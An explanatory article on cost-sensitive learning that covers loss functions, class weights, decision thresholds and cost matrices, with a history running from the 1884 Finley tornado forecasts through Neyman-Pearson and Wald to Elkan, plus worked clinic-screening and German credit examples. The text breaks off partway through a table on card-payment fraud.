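# Cost-sensitive learning and loss design: how machine learning systems encode which errors matter

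## What are losses, error costs, class weights and decision thresholds?

Cost-sensitive learning is machine learning that treats some mistakes as worse than others. A program that reads medical scans can raise a false alarm or miss a tumour, and missing a tumour usually does far more harm. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe the field's aim as minimising the total cost of a system's errors, whereas most learning algorithms minimise only the number of errors. Loss design is the closely related task of choosing the formula that a system minimises while it learns. In both, engineers express their priorities as numbers, most of which have defaults in standard software.

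### From examples to a decision

The simplest system of this kind is a binary classifier, which sorts cases into two classes, such as ill and healthy. By convention, the class of interest is called the "positive" class. To build a classifier, engineers collect training examples, each of which pairs a description of one case (a patient's age and blood values, say) with a label that records the truth. The engineers then choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns a description into a prediction. They also choose a loss function, which scores each prediction against the label. The score is lowest for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. Training adjusts the numbers in the model to make the average loss over the examples as small as possible.

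An obvious choice is the 0-1 loss, which is zero for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Its average is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. But common training methods move each adjustable number slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Such a small step usually changes no answers, so the 0-1 loss stays flat and does not indicate which direction to move. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives this as the reason common algorithms minimise a smoother substitute and then apply a cut-off to the result.

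The usual substitute is cross-entropy, or log loss, which *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes as the most common choice in modern neural networks. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. If a patient is ill and the model gave illness a 90% chance, the loss is about 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6, so the loss is greatest when the model is confident and wrong. Cross-entropy is also a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability.

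Many classification models output a probability, which someone still has to turn into an action. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the free software library scikit-learn, illustrates the difference with a weather forecast, where estimating the chance of rain is separate from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Engineers make the decision by setting a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the system treats a case as positive. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns one email a 99% probability of being spam and another 51%. A threshold of 50% sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 95% sends only the first, even though the model and its predictions are the same.

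A threshold is easiest to interpret when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%, about 30 should have a malignant tumour (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*). Many models are not calibrated. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, random forests (models that average many decision trees) rarely produce probabilities near 0 or 1, while naive Bayes tends to push them towards 0 or 1. A threshold of 20% on uncalibrated scores may correspond to a real risk of 10% or 40%.

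### Ten ill people in a thousand

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease and 10 of them have it. The base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, is 1%. Each prediction has one of four outcomes. A true positive is an ill person the classifier flags, and a true negative is a healthy person it clears. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. The table compares a classifier that labels everyone healthy with one that flags 60 people, nine of whom are ill.

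| Outcome | Labels everyone healthy | Flags 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 9 |
| False negatives (missed cases) | 10 | 1 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 0 | 51 |
| True negatives | 990 | 939 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The first classifier is 99% accurate but misses all ten ill people. Google uses the same proportions in its guide to accuracy and related measures, and calls such a model useless. The second classifier detects nine of the ten but makes 52 errors instead of 10, so its accuracy is lower.

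Which classifier is better depends on the error costs, meaning how bad each mistake is in the world. Suppose a false alarm costs one unit, for a follow-up test and an anxious week, and a missed case costs 100. The first classifier then costs 1,000 units and the second 151. If the disease is mild and soon shows itself anyway, a missed case might cost only five units. The first classifier, which labels everyone healthy, then has the lower total, at 50 units against 56. The two break even when a missed case costs between five and six times as much as a false alarm, and the clinic can't learn from patients' records which side of that point the disease falls on. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from this kind of comparison. It takes a cost matrix, a table with the cost of each possible prediction for each possible truth, and chooses the prediction with the lowest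 expected cost.

Training can easily produce the 99% classifier without anyone wanting it. If the records contain nothing that distinguishes ill people from healthy ones, the model that minimises cross-entropy will report a 1% risk for everybody, with an average loss of 0.056. Reporting 10% for everybody would raise the loss to 0.127, and reporting 0.1% would raise it to 0.070. The 1% figure is perfectly calibrated, but it is far below a threshold of 50%, so the system clears all 1,000 people. Better records would only partly help, because a model that identified a group with a 30% risk, thirty times the base rate, would still clear everyone in it.

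### Where a priority can enter

The loss function is the earliest place to express which errors matter more, since an engineer can make it penalise a missed case more than a false alarm. In practice, other considerations tend to determine the choice of loss. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the form of a loss as a balance between the problem and the computational constraints of minimising it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, observe that practitioners use log loss and squared error largely because both are differentiable. Habit probably plays a part too. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites experiments in which squared error matched or outperformed cross-entropy on classification tasks.

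Engineers can also keep a standard loss and change how much each example counts. A class weight multiplies the loss on every training example of one class. Resampling has a similar effect by duplicating, generating or discarding examples until the classes have the desired proportions. If the clinic gives each ill person a weight of 99, its ten ill people count for as much in training as the 990 healthy ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a formula for a weighted model's output. Under that formula, the output of the uninformative model above would move from 1% for everybody to 50%. This output reflects the extra weight on ill people, so it can't be read as a patient's chance of being ill.

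Changing the threshold allows the same kind of adjustment after training. Lowering it typically reduces false negatives and increases false positives (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Wynants and colleagues show how large the effect can be with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 50%, ADNEX detects 76% of the cancers and gives false alarms for 10% of the patients with benign tumours. At 6%, it detects 98% of the cancers but gives false alarms for 39% of the patients with benign tumours. Total errors on these data are lowest at a threshold of 31%, rather than 50%.

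The metric engineers use to pick a model also encodes which errors matter, though less visibly. They usually train several candidates and keep the one that scores best on fresh data, so a clinic that selects by accuracy would reject the classifier that finds nine of its ten patients. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT. Tools that adjust the threshold also need a metric, and the tuner in scikit-learn maximises balanced accuracy by default. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill people the classifier flags and the share of healthy people it clears. In the screening example, this makes one missed case count as much as 99 false alarms, because healthy people outnumber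 ill people by 99 to 1. That ratio may be sensible for a given disease, but the make-up of the sample is an odd basis for setting it. Scikit-learn's developers warn users to choose a metric that suits their own case.

Many systems have several objectives, and engineers often combine them into one number with a weighted sum, a step known as scalarisation. The weights determine how much of one objective is worth giving up for a unit of another. Gans discusses language models that companies train on human ratings to be both helpful and harmless. He argues that a single fixed weighting of such aims works well while everyone wants the same balance, but accommodates users who want a different one less well.

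### Chosen, incidental and inherited trade-offs

People can arrive at the same number in different ways. Sometimes a person compares the alternatives, picks one and explains why, as with the 6% threshold for ADNEX. Wynants and colleagues estimated how many patients die or suffer severe complications after each outcome: 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one, and 5% after surgery on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore spares 80 patients in 100 from death or severe complications, which is 16 times the 5 in 100 harmed by a false alarm. A short formula converts that ratio into a threshold of 6%. The estimates are rough and illustrative, but a surgeon who thinks they are wrong can replace them and recalculate the threshold.

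In other cases people set the number deliberately, but for a reason that has little to do with errors, such as speed, convention or a business target. Cross-entropy is popular largely because it is easy to train with. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) studied a medical example in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. Guidelines often use round-number cut-offs because doctors can remember them and apply them consistently. Two standard severity scores for intensive care have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the hospital records they analysed, the risk of death rose up to about that level and then fell among patients with even higher values. They think the most likely explanation is that the sickest patients received aggressive treatment that might also have helped those just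 below the cut-off. Such records cannot prove this, although the team did find that kidney replacement therapy became more common where the risk dropped.

An inherited default is a setting that fixes a trade-off although nobody compared it with an alternative. The standard example is the 50% threshold, which scikit-learn hard-codes for binary classifiers that output probabilities. Scikit-learn's developers call this threshold "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, regard it as a convention without a clear principle behind it. They consider it well justified when the two kinds of error cause equal losses and the prediction model is correctly specified, but generally not otherwise.

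*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of research on a popular dataset about telephone customers who cancel their contracts, estimates how much a default threshold can cost. Almost all the published studies report results at 50% or, less often, at the threshold that maximises F1, a score that balances the share of leavers found against the share of alarms that are correct. If a lost customer costs 24 months of revenue and a retention offer costs $50, as the audit assumes, the cheapest threshold is between 4% and 7%. It saves about $78,000 per 1,000 customers compared with the F1 threshold. This assumes that every leaver who receives the offer stays. If only one in ten did, the same arithmetic would raise the best threshold roughly tenfold, to around the 50% that the audit criticises. The studies' default may therefore cost less than the audit suggests, but researchers can't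 tell without considering how often the offer succeeds.

It is sometimes unclear why a decision threshold was set where it was. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body that issues treatment guidelines, recommends preventive treatment for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%, and annual surveillance for women below that threshold. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the figure in the documentation. The panel may well have weighed the harms carefully, but a patient cannot check this, and the threshold does not change with her age or other illnesses.

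Keeping a default setting still trades one kind of error against another. A clinic that keeps the threshold at 50% will miss some patients and falsely alarm others, just as a clinic that picks 5% will. If the probabilities are calibrated, the 50% threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Philosophers of science have made the point more broadly. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats technical choices as value-laden because they promote some characteristics of a system over others. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) says that engineers often make such choices without later discussing them as choices.

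A default is not necessarily wrong. Ling and Sheng point out that when positives are very rare, labelling everything negative is often the right answer if the goal really is the highest accuracy and future cases resemble the training data. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for costs are scarce. A clinic that guesses at them could end up with a worse threshold than the default. In the screening example, a 50% threshold would be reasonable if a missed case did about as much harm as a false alarm, but doctors generally consider a missed case worse when the illness is severe.

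## Where did the idea that errors have different costs come from?

Meteorologists were arguing about the costs of forecasting errors in the 1880s, and statisticians built a general theory of such costs between 1933 and 1950. Machine learning researchers mostly compared their programs by accuracy during the 1980s and 1990s, and their work on error costs became an organised subject only around 2000.

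### Tornado forecasts in 1884

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the dispute that followed. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. But tornadoes followed only 51 of them, so a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Grove Karl Gilbert pointed this out within two months. Someone signing as "G" had already written in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95%. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh (2024) suspects that this was also Gilbert, but nobody has confirmed it.

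The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied in *Science* with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce imagined that Finley's record came from an infallible forecaster who made some of the predictions and a guesser who made the rest, and he calculated the infallible forecaster's share. It equals the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted (28 of 51) minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm (72 of 2,752), or 0.52. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale. On Finley's data, one missed tornado counts as much as 54 false alarms under both measures.

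Peirce gave a second formula, in which the user supplies the values of the outcomes. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* presents it as the average profit per forecast, (p × hits − l × false alarms) / N, where p is the profit from a correct warning, l is the loss from a false alarm and N is the number of forecasts. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so the total is positive if p is more than about 2.6 times l. If p is less than that, people would have been better off without the warnings. Murphy thinks this may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

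Peirce saw that forecasts with more than two possible outcomes would require someone to "assign relative values or measures to the different kinds of mistakes". This is close to a description of a cost matrix. Peirce said he had a solution for this case but, as Beh notes, did not include it in the paper.

Six years later, a writer named Nichols put the idea of a decision threshold into words. Nichols argued that a forecast is justified at a lower probability when a correct one is worth more relative to the harm of a wrong one. A probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might therefore be too low to justify an ordinary forecast of rain. Others in the debate saw a difficulty that persists today. Clayton noted in 1891 that the consequences were hard to work out in dollars, and Köppen, in Germany, observed that the same forecasts could be worth quite different amounts to different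 people.

### From two kinds of error to a theory of decisions

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for rules for testing hypotheses against data that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. They gave up on establishing whether any single hypothesis was true. Such a rule can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is that a patient is healthy, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a missed case.

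Neyman and Pearson's method first limits how often a test may reject a true hypothesis, such as once in a hundred times. Among the tests within that limit, it selects the one that most often rejects the hypothesis when a given alternative is true. This test computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis when the ratio exceeds a cut-off.

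The mathematics does not determine what the limit should be. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. The balance, they wrote, "must be left to the investigator". In *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they already thought that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis could very rarely be put into numbers.

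Investigators were left to balance false alarms against missed cases themselves, which made it easy to adopt a convention, and many limited the false alarm rate to 5%. In the screening clinic with 990 healthy people, that limit allows about 50 false alarms, whether a missed case costs five units or 100.

Birnbaum (1977) regards Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper as the first to formulate hypothesis testing in a way that fits a decision problem, but it had no explicit place for costs. Abraham Wald added one in a 1939 paper and developed the theory in a 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. According to MacTutor, an online archive of mathematicians' biographies, the 1939 framework could cover both hypothesis testing and the estimation of unknown quantities.

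A decision function, in Wald's theory, is a rule that assigns a decision to every possible set of data. A weight function W(θ, d) gives the cost of making decision d when the truth is θ. Statisticians now call W a loss function, although it measures harm in the world and serves the same purpose as a cost matrix. The risk of a decision function δ is its expected cost for a given truth, averaged over the data that might turn up:

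R(θ, δ) = E[W(θ, δ(X))], where X is the data and θ is the truth that generates them.

Suppose again that a missed case at the screening clinic costs 100 units and a false alarm costs one. The clinic could flag nobody, flag everybody or use the classifier that finds nine of the ten ill people and wrongly flags 51 of the 990 healthy ones.

| Decision function | Risk if the person is ill | Risk if the person is healthy | Average risk at a 1% base rate | Worst risk |
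|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Follow the classifier | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

No option has the lowest risk for both ill and healthy patients, so the clinic needs a further principle to choose between them. The Bayes rule weights each risk by the probability that a patient is ill or healthy and picks the option with the lowest average, which here means following the classifier. The minimax rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case risk, which means flagging everybody. Because minimax ignores the base rate, it is attractive when nobody knows how common the disease is, but it is a poor choice for a clinic that knows 99% of its patients are healthy. The two rules agree in this example once more than about 9% of patients are ill.

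Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, if a decision function cannot be improved for one possible truth without becoming worse for another, then it is a Bayes rule for some assignment of probabilities to those truths, or a limit of such rules. Someone who uses such a function therefore acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible truths, even if they never wrote any down.

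Not everyone accepted costs as a necessary input. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1955 that a scientist doing pure research can't put a price on a wrong conclusion. Birnbaum gives the standard contrasting example of a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample to decide whether to sell the batch, and who can estimate what a returned lamp costs. Fisher's objection carries less weight for a spam filter or a screening programme, where each prediction leads to an action whose consequences people can at least estimate.

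### Weather, radar, character recognition and medicine

Meteorologists returned to the economics of forecasts in the 1950s, and J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier published the best-known analysis in 1955. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for a cost C, and would lose L if frost struck the unprotected trees. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If protection costs $1,000 and the crop at risk is worth $20,000, the grower should act on any probability above 5%. A neighbour with the same protection cost but only $2,000 at risk should act only above 50%. A forecast of 20% is useful to both, but only the first grower should protect the orchard.

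Forecasting centres still use this reasoning. *Decisions, decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses a scale on which 0 is the value of relying on the local climate alone and 1 is the value of perfect forecasts. Users for whom the forecasts score below 0 would do better to ignore them. In 1890, Nichols had asked for a similar comparison between official forecasts and what people could work out from experience and the look of the sky.

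Radar engineers had to decide whether a faint signal was an aircraft or noise. Signal detection theory, which researchers including Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox developed in the early 1950s, uses the same likelihood ratio as Neyman and Pearson. If correct responses cost nothing, the cheapest rule is to report an aircraft when the ratio exceeds

(probability of noise alone / probability of an aircraft) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

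If aircraft appear in one sweep in 1,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the two factors nearly cancel and the cut-off is about one. The operator should then report an aircraft whenever the signal would be more probable with an aircraft present than with noise alone. For a signal that barely passes this test, the chance of an aircraft is still only about one in 1,000, but a miss is serious enough to justify the report. It is difficult to infer someone's priorities from a cut-off alone, because a high one might mean that they consider false alarms serious or that they expect few aircraft. Engineers who couldn't estimate the costs or how often aircraft would appear often returned to Neyman and Pearson's approach of fixing the false alarm rate.

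In 1957, C. K. Chow applied Wald's theory to machines that read printed characters. Chow assigned costs to misreading a character and to declining to read it, so that a machine could leave doubtful characters for a person.

In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a treatment threshold in 1975. *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out the reasoning. Let P be the profit from treating a person who has the disease and L the loss from treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when pP is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p is above L/(L + P). This formula turned a ratio of 16 to 1 into the 6% threshold for ovarian tumours. It is also the cost-loss ratio in different notation. If C is the cost of protecting a crop and L is now the loss from an unprotected frost, a grower gains L − C by protecting against a frost that comes and loses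 C by protecting needlessly, so the threshold is C/(C + L − C), or C/L.

The inputs are no easier to obtain in medicine than they were for Clayton. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers introduced, avoids this problem by calculating results for a range of thresholds, so that doctors with different priorities can each use the result for their own threshold. The result at each threshold is the net benefit, which equals Peirce's 1884 profit formula divided by p, the profit from correctly predicting an event.

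Some of these fields developed the idea more independently than others. Chow drew directly on Wald, as did some of the radar theorists, including David Middleton and David Van Meter, who named statistical decision theory in the title of a 1955 paper on detecting signals. Medical researchers seem to have arrived at the threshold on their own. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes Pauker and Kassirer's work as an independent introduction of the idea. Peirce's index reappeared at least twice. Beh points out that William Youden published the same formula in 1950 as a measure for medical tests, and Murphy found that a meteorologist proposed it again in 1987 under the name "true skill statistic". Murphy judged that few of the later writers on forecasting had read the papers of the 1880s.

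### How machine learning settled on accuracy

Machine learning researchers in the 1980s usually tested a program by counting its errors on fresh examples, probably more for convenience than on principle. From 1987, they shared datasets through a repository at the University of California, Irvine, and most of those datasets had labels but no error costs. A researcher comparing two programs by cost on 20 datasets would have had to invent 20 cost matrices, and a rival could have disputed every one. Measuring accuracy required no knowledge of the application, and Flores, Smith and colleagues grant that this gives it "a form of neutrality", even though it treats false positives and false negatives as equally costly.

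Methods that accounted for error costs were available by 1984, when Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published *Classification and Regression Trees* (CART). The book, which became a standard reference on decision trees, included error costs throughout. One of its methods multiplies the base rate of each class by the cost of misclassifying its members, rescales the results to add up to one, and builds the tree as if all errors were equally bad. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the method builds the tree as if half the screening clinic's patients were ill, as a class weight of 99 would. All four worked in statistics, where explicit costs had been familiar since Wald.

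Peter Turney showed in the 1990s that errors were only one of the costs to consider. A program that diagnoses patients may need blood tests, for instance, and a test can cost more than its information is worth. Turney's 2000 paper, *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, lists nine categories of cost, including those of paying an expert to label examples, running computations and acting on a prediction.

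Most learning programs still had no setting for error costs, and redesigning each one would have been slow. In 1999, Pedro Domingos introduced MetaCost, a procedure that makes almost any classifier take these costs into account. It trains several copies of the classifier on random samples of the data and averages their outputs to estimate the probability of each class for every training example. It then replaces each example's label with the prediction with the lowest expected cost, and trains a final classifier on the new labels. For example, a patient recorded as healthy might be relabeled "ill" because a 5% risk of illness is enough to justify an alarm.

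Two workshops brought the researchers together in 2000. One, at the machine learning conference ICML, was about cost-sensitive learning. The other, at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, was about datasets in which one class is rare. In 2001, Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* set out how a cost matrix determines the best prediction.

The next difficulty was that the costs might be unknown. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a message to a data mining newsletter, Elkan (2001) announced work with Bianca Zadrozny on cases where the cost of an error varies from one example to the next. Their test data came from a 1998 contest about which past donors a charity should write to. Missing a generous donor costs more than missing one who would give a dollar, but the records show gift sizes only for people who gave,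 and they are not typical of everyone on the mailing list. Zadrozny and Elkan corrected for this with a method from the economist James Heckman and reported better results than MetaCost.

### Did machine learning forget about error costs?

Only some machine learning researchers neglected what Wald had taught about costs. Researchers in pattern recognition, a neighbouring subject with many of the same problems, kept costs in their textbooks. Richard Duda and Peter Hart's *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973) introduced classification through Bayesian decision theory, with a cost for each combination of action and true class. A few large comparisons of learning programs also included costs. The European StatLog project, which published its results in 1994, used a German credit dataset in which accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as refusing a good one.

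Costs disappeared mainly from the routine experiments that tested whether a new learning program was better than an old one. Researchers who reported accuracy were still using a special case of Wald's theory, the 0-1 loss, but few had reason to think about the costs it implies, because those costs were the same for every dataset. Statisticians had done something similar when they adopted a 5% limit for hypothesis tests, although Neyman and Pearson had told them to consider the consequences.

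The work around 2000 only partly changed these habits. Flores, Schiff and colleagues reviewed 2024 conference papers and found that accuracy was still the most common metric for binary classifiers at ICML, the conference that had hosted the workshop on costs. But engineers who build models for high-stakes decisions often do include costs. According to *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), it is standard practice to train such models with losses that reflect experts' views of how bad each error is.

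## How does a table of error costs determine a decision?

A cost matrix and a set of probabilities are enough to determine a decision. For each prediction the system could make, multiply its cost under each possible truth by the probability of that truth, and add up the results. The lowest-expected-cost rule is to choose the prediction with the smallest total. If c(i, j) is the cost of predicting class i when the truth is class j, and P(j | x) is the probability that a case with description x belongs to class j, the expected cost of predicting i is

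Σⱼ P(j | x) × c(i, j).

Elkan points out that this rule can favour acting as if something improbable were true. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

### From four costs to one threshold

With two classes, the matrix has four entries. The first index of each entry is the predicted class and the second is the true class, with 0 for negative and 1 for positive.

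| | Truly healthy | Truly ill |
|---|---|---|
| Predict healthy | c00 | c01 (missed case) |
| Predict ill | c10 (false alarm) | c11 |

If a patient has probability p of being ill, the expected cost of flagging them is (1 − p)c10 + p·c11, and the expected cost of clearing them is (1 − p)c00 + p·c01. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)(c10 − c00) ≤ p(c01 − c11).

The left side is the extra cost of flagging a healthy person, weighted by the chance that the patient is healthy. The right side is the extra cost of clearing an ill person, weighted by the chance that the patient is ill. The two sides are equal at

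p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11),

and the clinic should flag anyone whose risk is at least p*. This is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, L/(L + P), with L = c10 − c00 and P = c01 − c11.

Suppose correct predictions at the screening clinic cost nothing and a false alarm costs one unit. The table shows what the rule implies for a patient with a 5% risk, for different costs of a missed case.

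| Missed case : false alarm | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of clearing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 9:1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 99:1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 1% |

The clinic should flag this patient only at 99:1. A mistake about the ratio changes the decision only for patients whose risk lies between the right threshold and the wrong one. If the clinic used 9:1 when the true ratio was 99:1, it would wrongly clear everyone with a risk between 1% and 10%.

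The base rate does not appear in the formula, because it affects the decision only through p. At a cost ratio of 99:1, the uninformative model that reports a 1% risk for everybody puts each person exactly at the threshold. Flagging all 1,000 people would cost 990 units in false alarms, the same as clearing them all would cost in missed cases.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual decisions. The second assumption may not hold for a clinic with 50 follow-up appointments a week, because a false alarm does more harm when it takes the last appointment.

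### Which cost matrices make sense?

Elkan gives two conditions for a reasonable two-class cost matrix: c10 must be greater than c00, and c01 must be greater than c11. This means a wrong prediction must cost more than a right one, whichever class the case belongs to. If only the first condition fails, labeling every case positive is best. If only the second fails, labeling every case negative is best.

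Elkan leaves the reader to work out what happens when both conditions fail. If both inequalities are reversed, so is the decision rule, and the clinic would flag only patients whose risk is below the threshold. This can easily happen if someone enters gains where a program expects costs. For example, scikit-learn's model selection tools treat higher scores as better, so its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* gives a lender's two errors values of −1 and −5. If an engineer copied those values into a program that minimises costs, the program would refuse the safest applicants and approve the riskiest.

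If every cost in one row of the matrix is at least as high as the cost in the same column of another row, the system never needs to make the first row's prediction, whatever the probabilities. Elkan says that the first row "dominates" the second, although game theorists use the word the other way round. The two reasonableness conditions ensure that neither row of a two-class matrix dominates the other.

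However, checking for dominance does not find every useless option. Suppose the clinic, with its 99:1 costs, could also ask a patient to return in a year, which costs 0.5 units if the patient is healthy and 60 units if the patient is ill. Neither of the other options dominates this one, because it costs less than flagging a healthy patient and less than clearing an ill one. But at every level of risk, either flagging or clearing has a lower expected cost. If the cost for an ill patient fell to 40 units, asking patients to return would have the lowest expected cost for risks between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

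Some changes to a matrix do not affect decisions. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the unit, as when a bank switches from dollars to cents. Adding the same number to every entry only changes the baseline from which the bank measures costs. Ling and Sheng show that adding a constant to a single column also leaves decisions unchanged. If the illness itself does 500 units of harm whatever the clinic decides, including that harm raises the expected costs of flagging and clearing by the same amount. For two classes, therefore, only the ratio of c01 − c11 to c10 − c00 affects decisions.

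Adding a constant to a row can change the decision, because the constant applies only when the system makes that prediction. If the follow-up test cost one unit more for everyone the clinic flags, the threshold at 99:1 would rise from 1% to 2%.

### The German credit dataset

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good credit risks and 300 bad. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* requires users to apply the dataset's cost matrix, which assigns a cost of 5 to approving a borrower who will default and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid.

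Elkan argues that these figures cannot describe the bank's finances. If the bank refuses a loan, no money changes hands, so the cost must be the same whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted. But the published matrix has 0 for refusing a bad applicant and 1 for refusing a good one. The 1 measures missed profit against what the bank could have earned, while the 5 measures lost money against what it had before. Measuring everything from the bank's position before the decision gives a corrected matrix, in which a negative cost is a profit.

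| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Published: refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Published: approve | 5 | 0 |
| Corrected: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected: approve | 5 | −1 |

Elkan tests the published matrix on two groups of four customers. In the first group, the bank approves one good and one bad applicant and refuses one of each. It earns 1 unit and loses 5, a net loss of 4. In the second group, it lends to four good customers and gains 4. The two outcomes differ by 8 units, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The corrected matrix gives 4 and −4, which differ by the correct 8.

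Both matrices lead to the same decisions. Let default be the positive class, so that refusing a loan means predicting "positive". The thresholds are then

published: (1 − 0) / (1 − 0 + 5 − 0) = 1/6

corrected: (0 − (−1)) / (0 − (−1) + 5 − 0) = 1/6.

The bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 16.7%. Both matrices give this threshold because the published matrix is the corrected one with 1 added to the "would repay" column. Ling and Sheng's standard simplification, which sets the cost of correct predictions to zero, would turn the corrected matrix into the published one.

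Elkan calls matrices of this kind logically contradictory, which is fair if the entries are meant to be cash amounts. But the published matrix is consistent if each entry is the amount by which a decision falls short of the best possible decision for that applicant. With perfect foresight, the bank would have earned 2 units from Elkan's first group. It lost 4 instead, a shortfall of 6, which matches the matrix.

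This version is also convenient for software. *Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* (2014) notes that several training methods use only the error costs in the matrix. Given the corrected matrix, such a method would assign no cost to refusing a good customer, so it would minimize total cost by refusing everyone.

The published matrix is misleading when people read its totals as profit or loss. Scikit-learn trains a model on 750 of the borrowers and tests it on the other 250, of whom 175 are good risks. The model scores −232 at the default threshold of 50% and −134 after tuning, which the guide describes as improving the gains by almost a factor of two. Correcting the baseline adds 1 for each of the 175 good risks, so the scores become −57 and +41. Tuning adds 98 units on either scale, but only the corrected scores show that it turns a loss into a profit.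 They also show that refusing everyone, for a score of 0, would have been better for the bank than using the model at 50%.

A comment in the guide's code gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, the ratio of the two costs. The break-even odds of default are 1 to 5, but those odds correspond to a probability of 1/6.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, as the comment says. The guide instead searches for the best threshold on held-out data and finds 2%. This is so far below 1/6 that the model's probabilities are probably not calibrated.

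The table's layout can also cause errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository puts the truth in the rows and the predictions in the columns, while Elkan does the opposite. Someone who mixed up the two would get a threshold of 5/6, and the bank would lend to people with an 80% risk of default.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of this dataset, the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and bad ones are heavily over-represented. Even a calibrated model trained on the data would therefore overstate the risk for ordinary applicants, and a threshold of 1/6 would refuse too many of them.

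### Costs that vary from case to case

A cost of 5 for every default can only be an average, since a bank loses more on a large loan than on a small one. Elkan gives an example from card payments, where x is the size of the transaction in dollars. The entries are benefits. Elkan generally prefers these to costs because they can all be measured from a natural baseline, the position before the decision.

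| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
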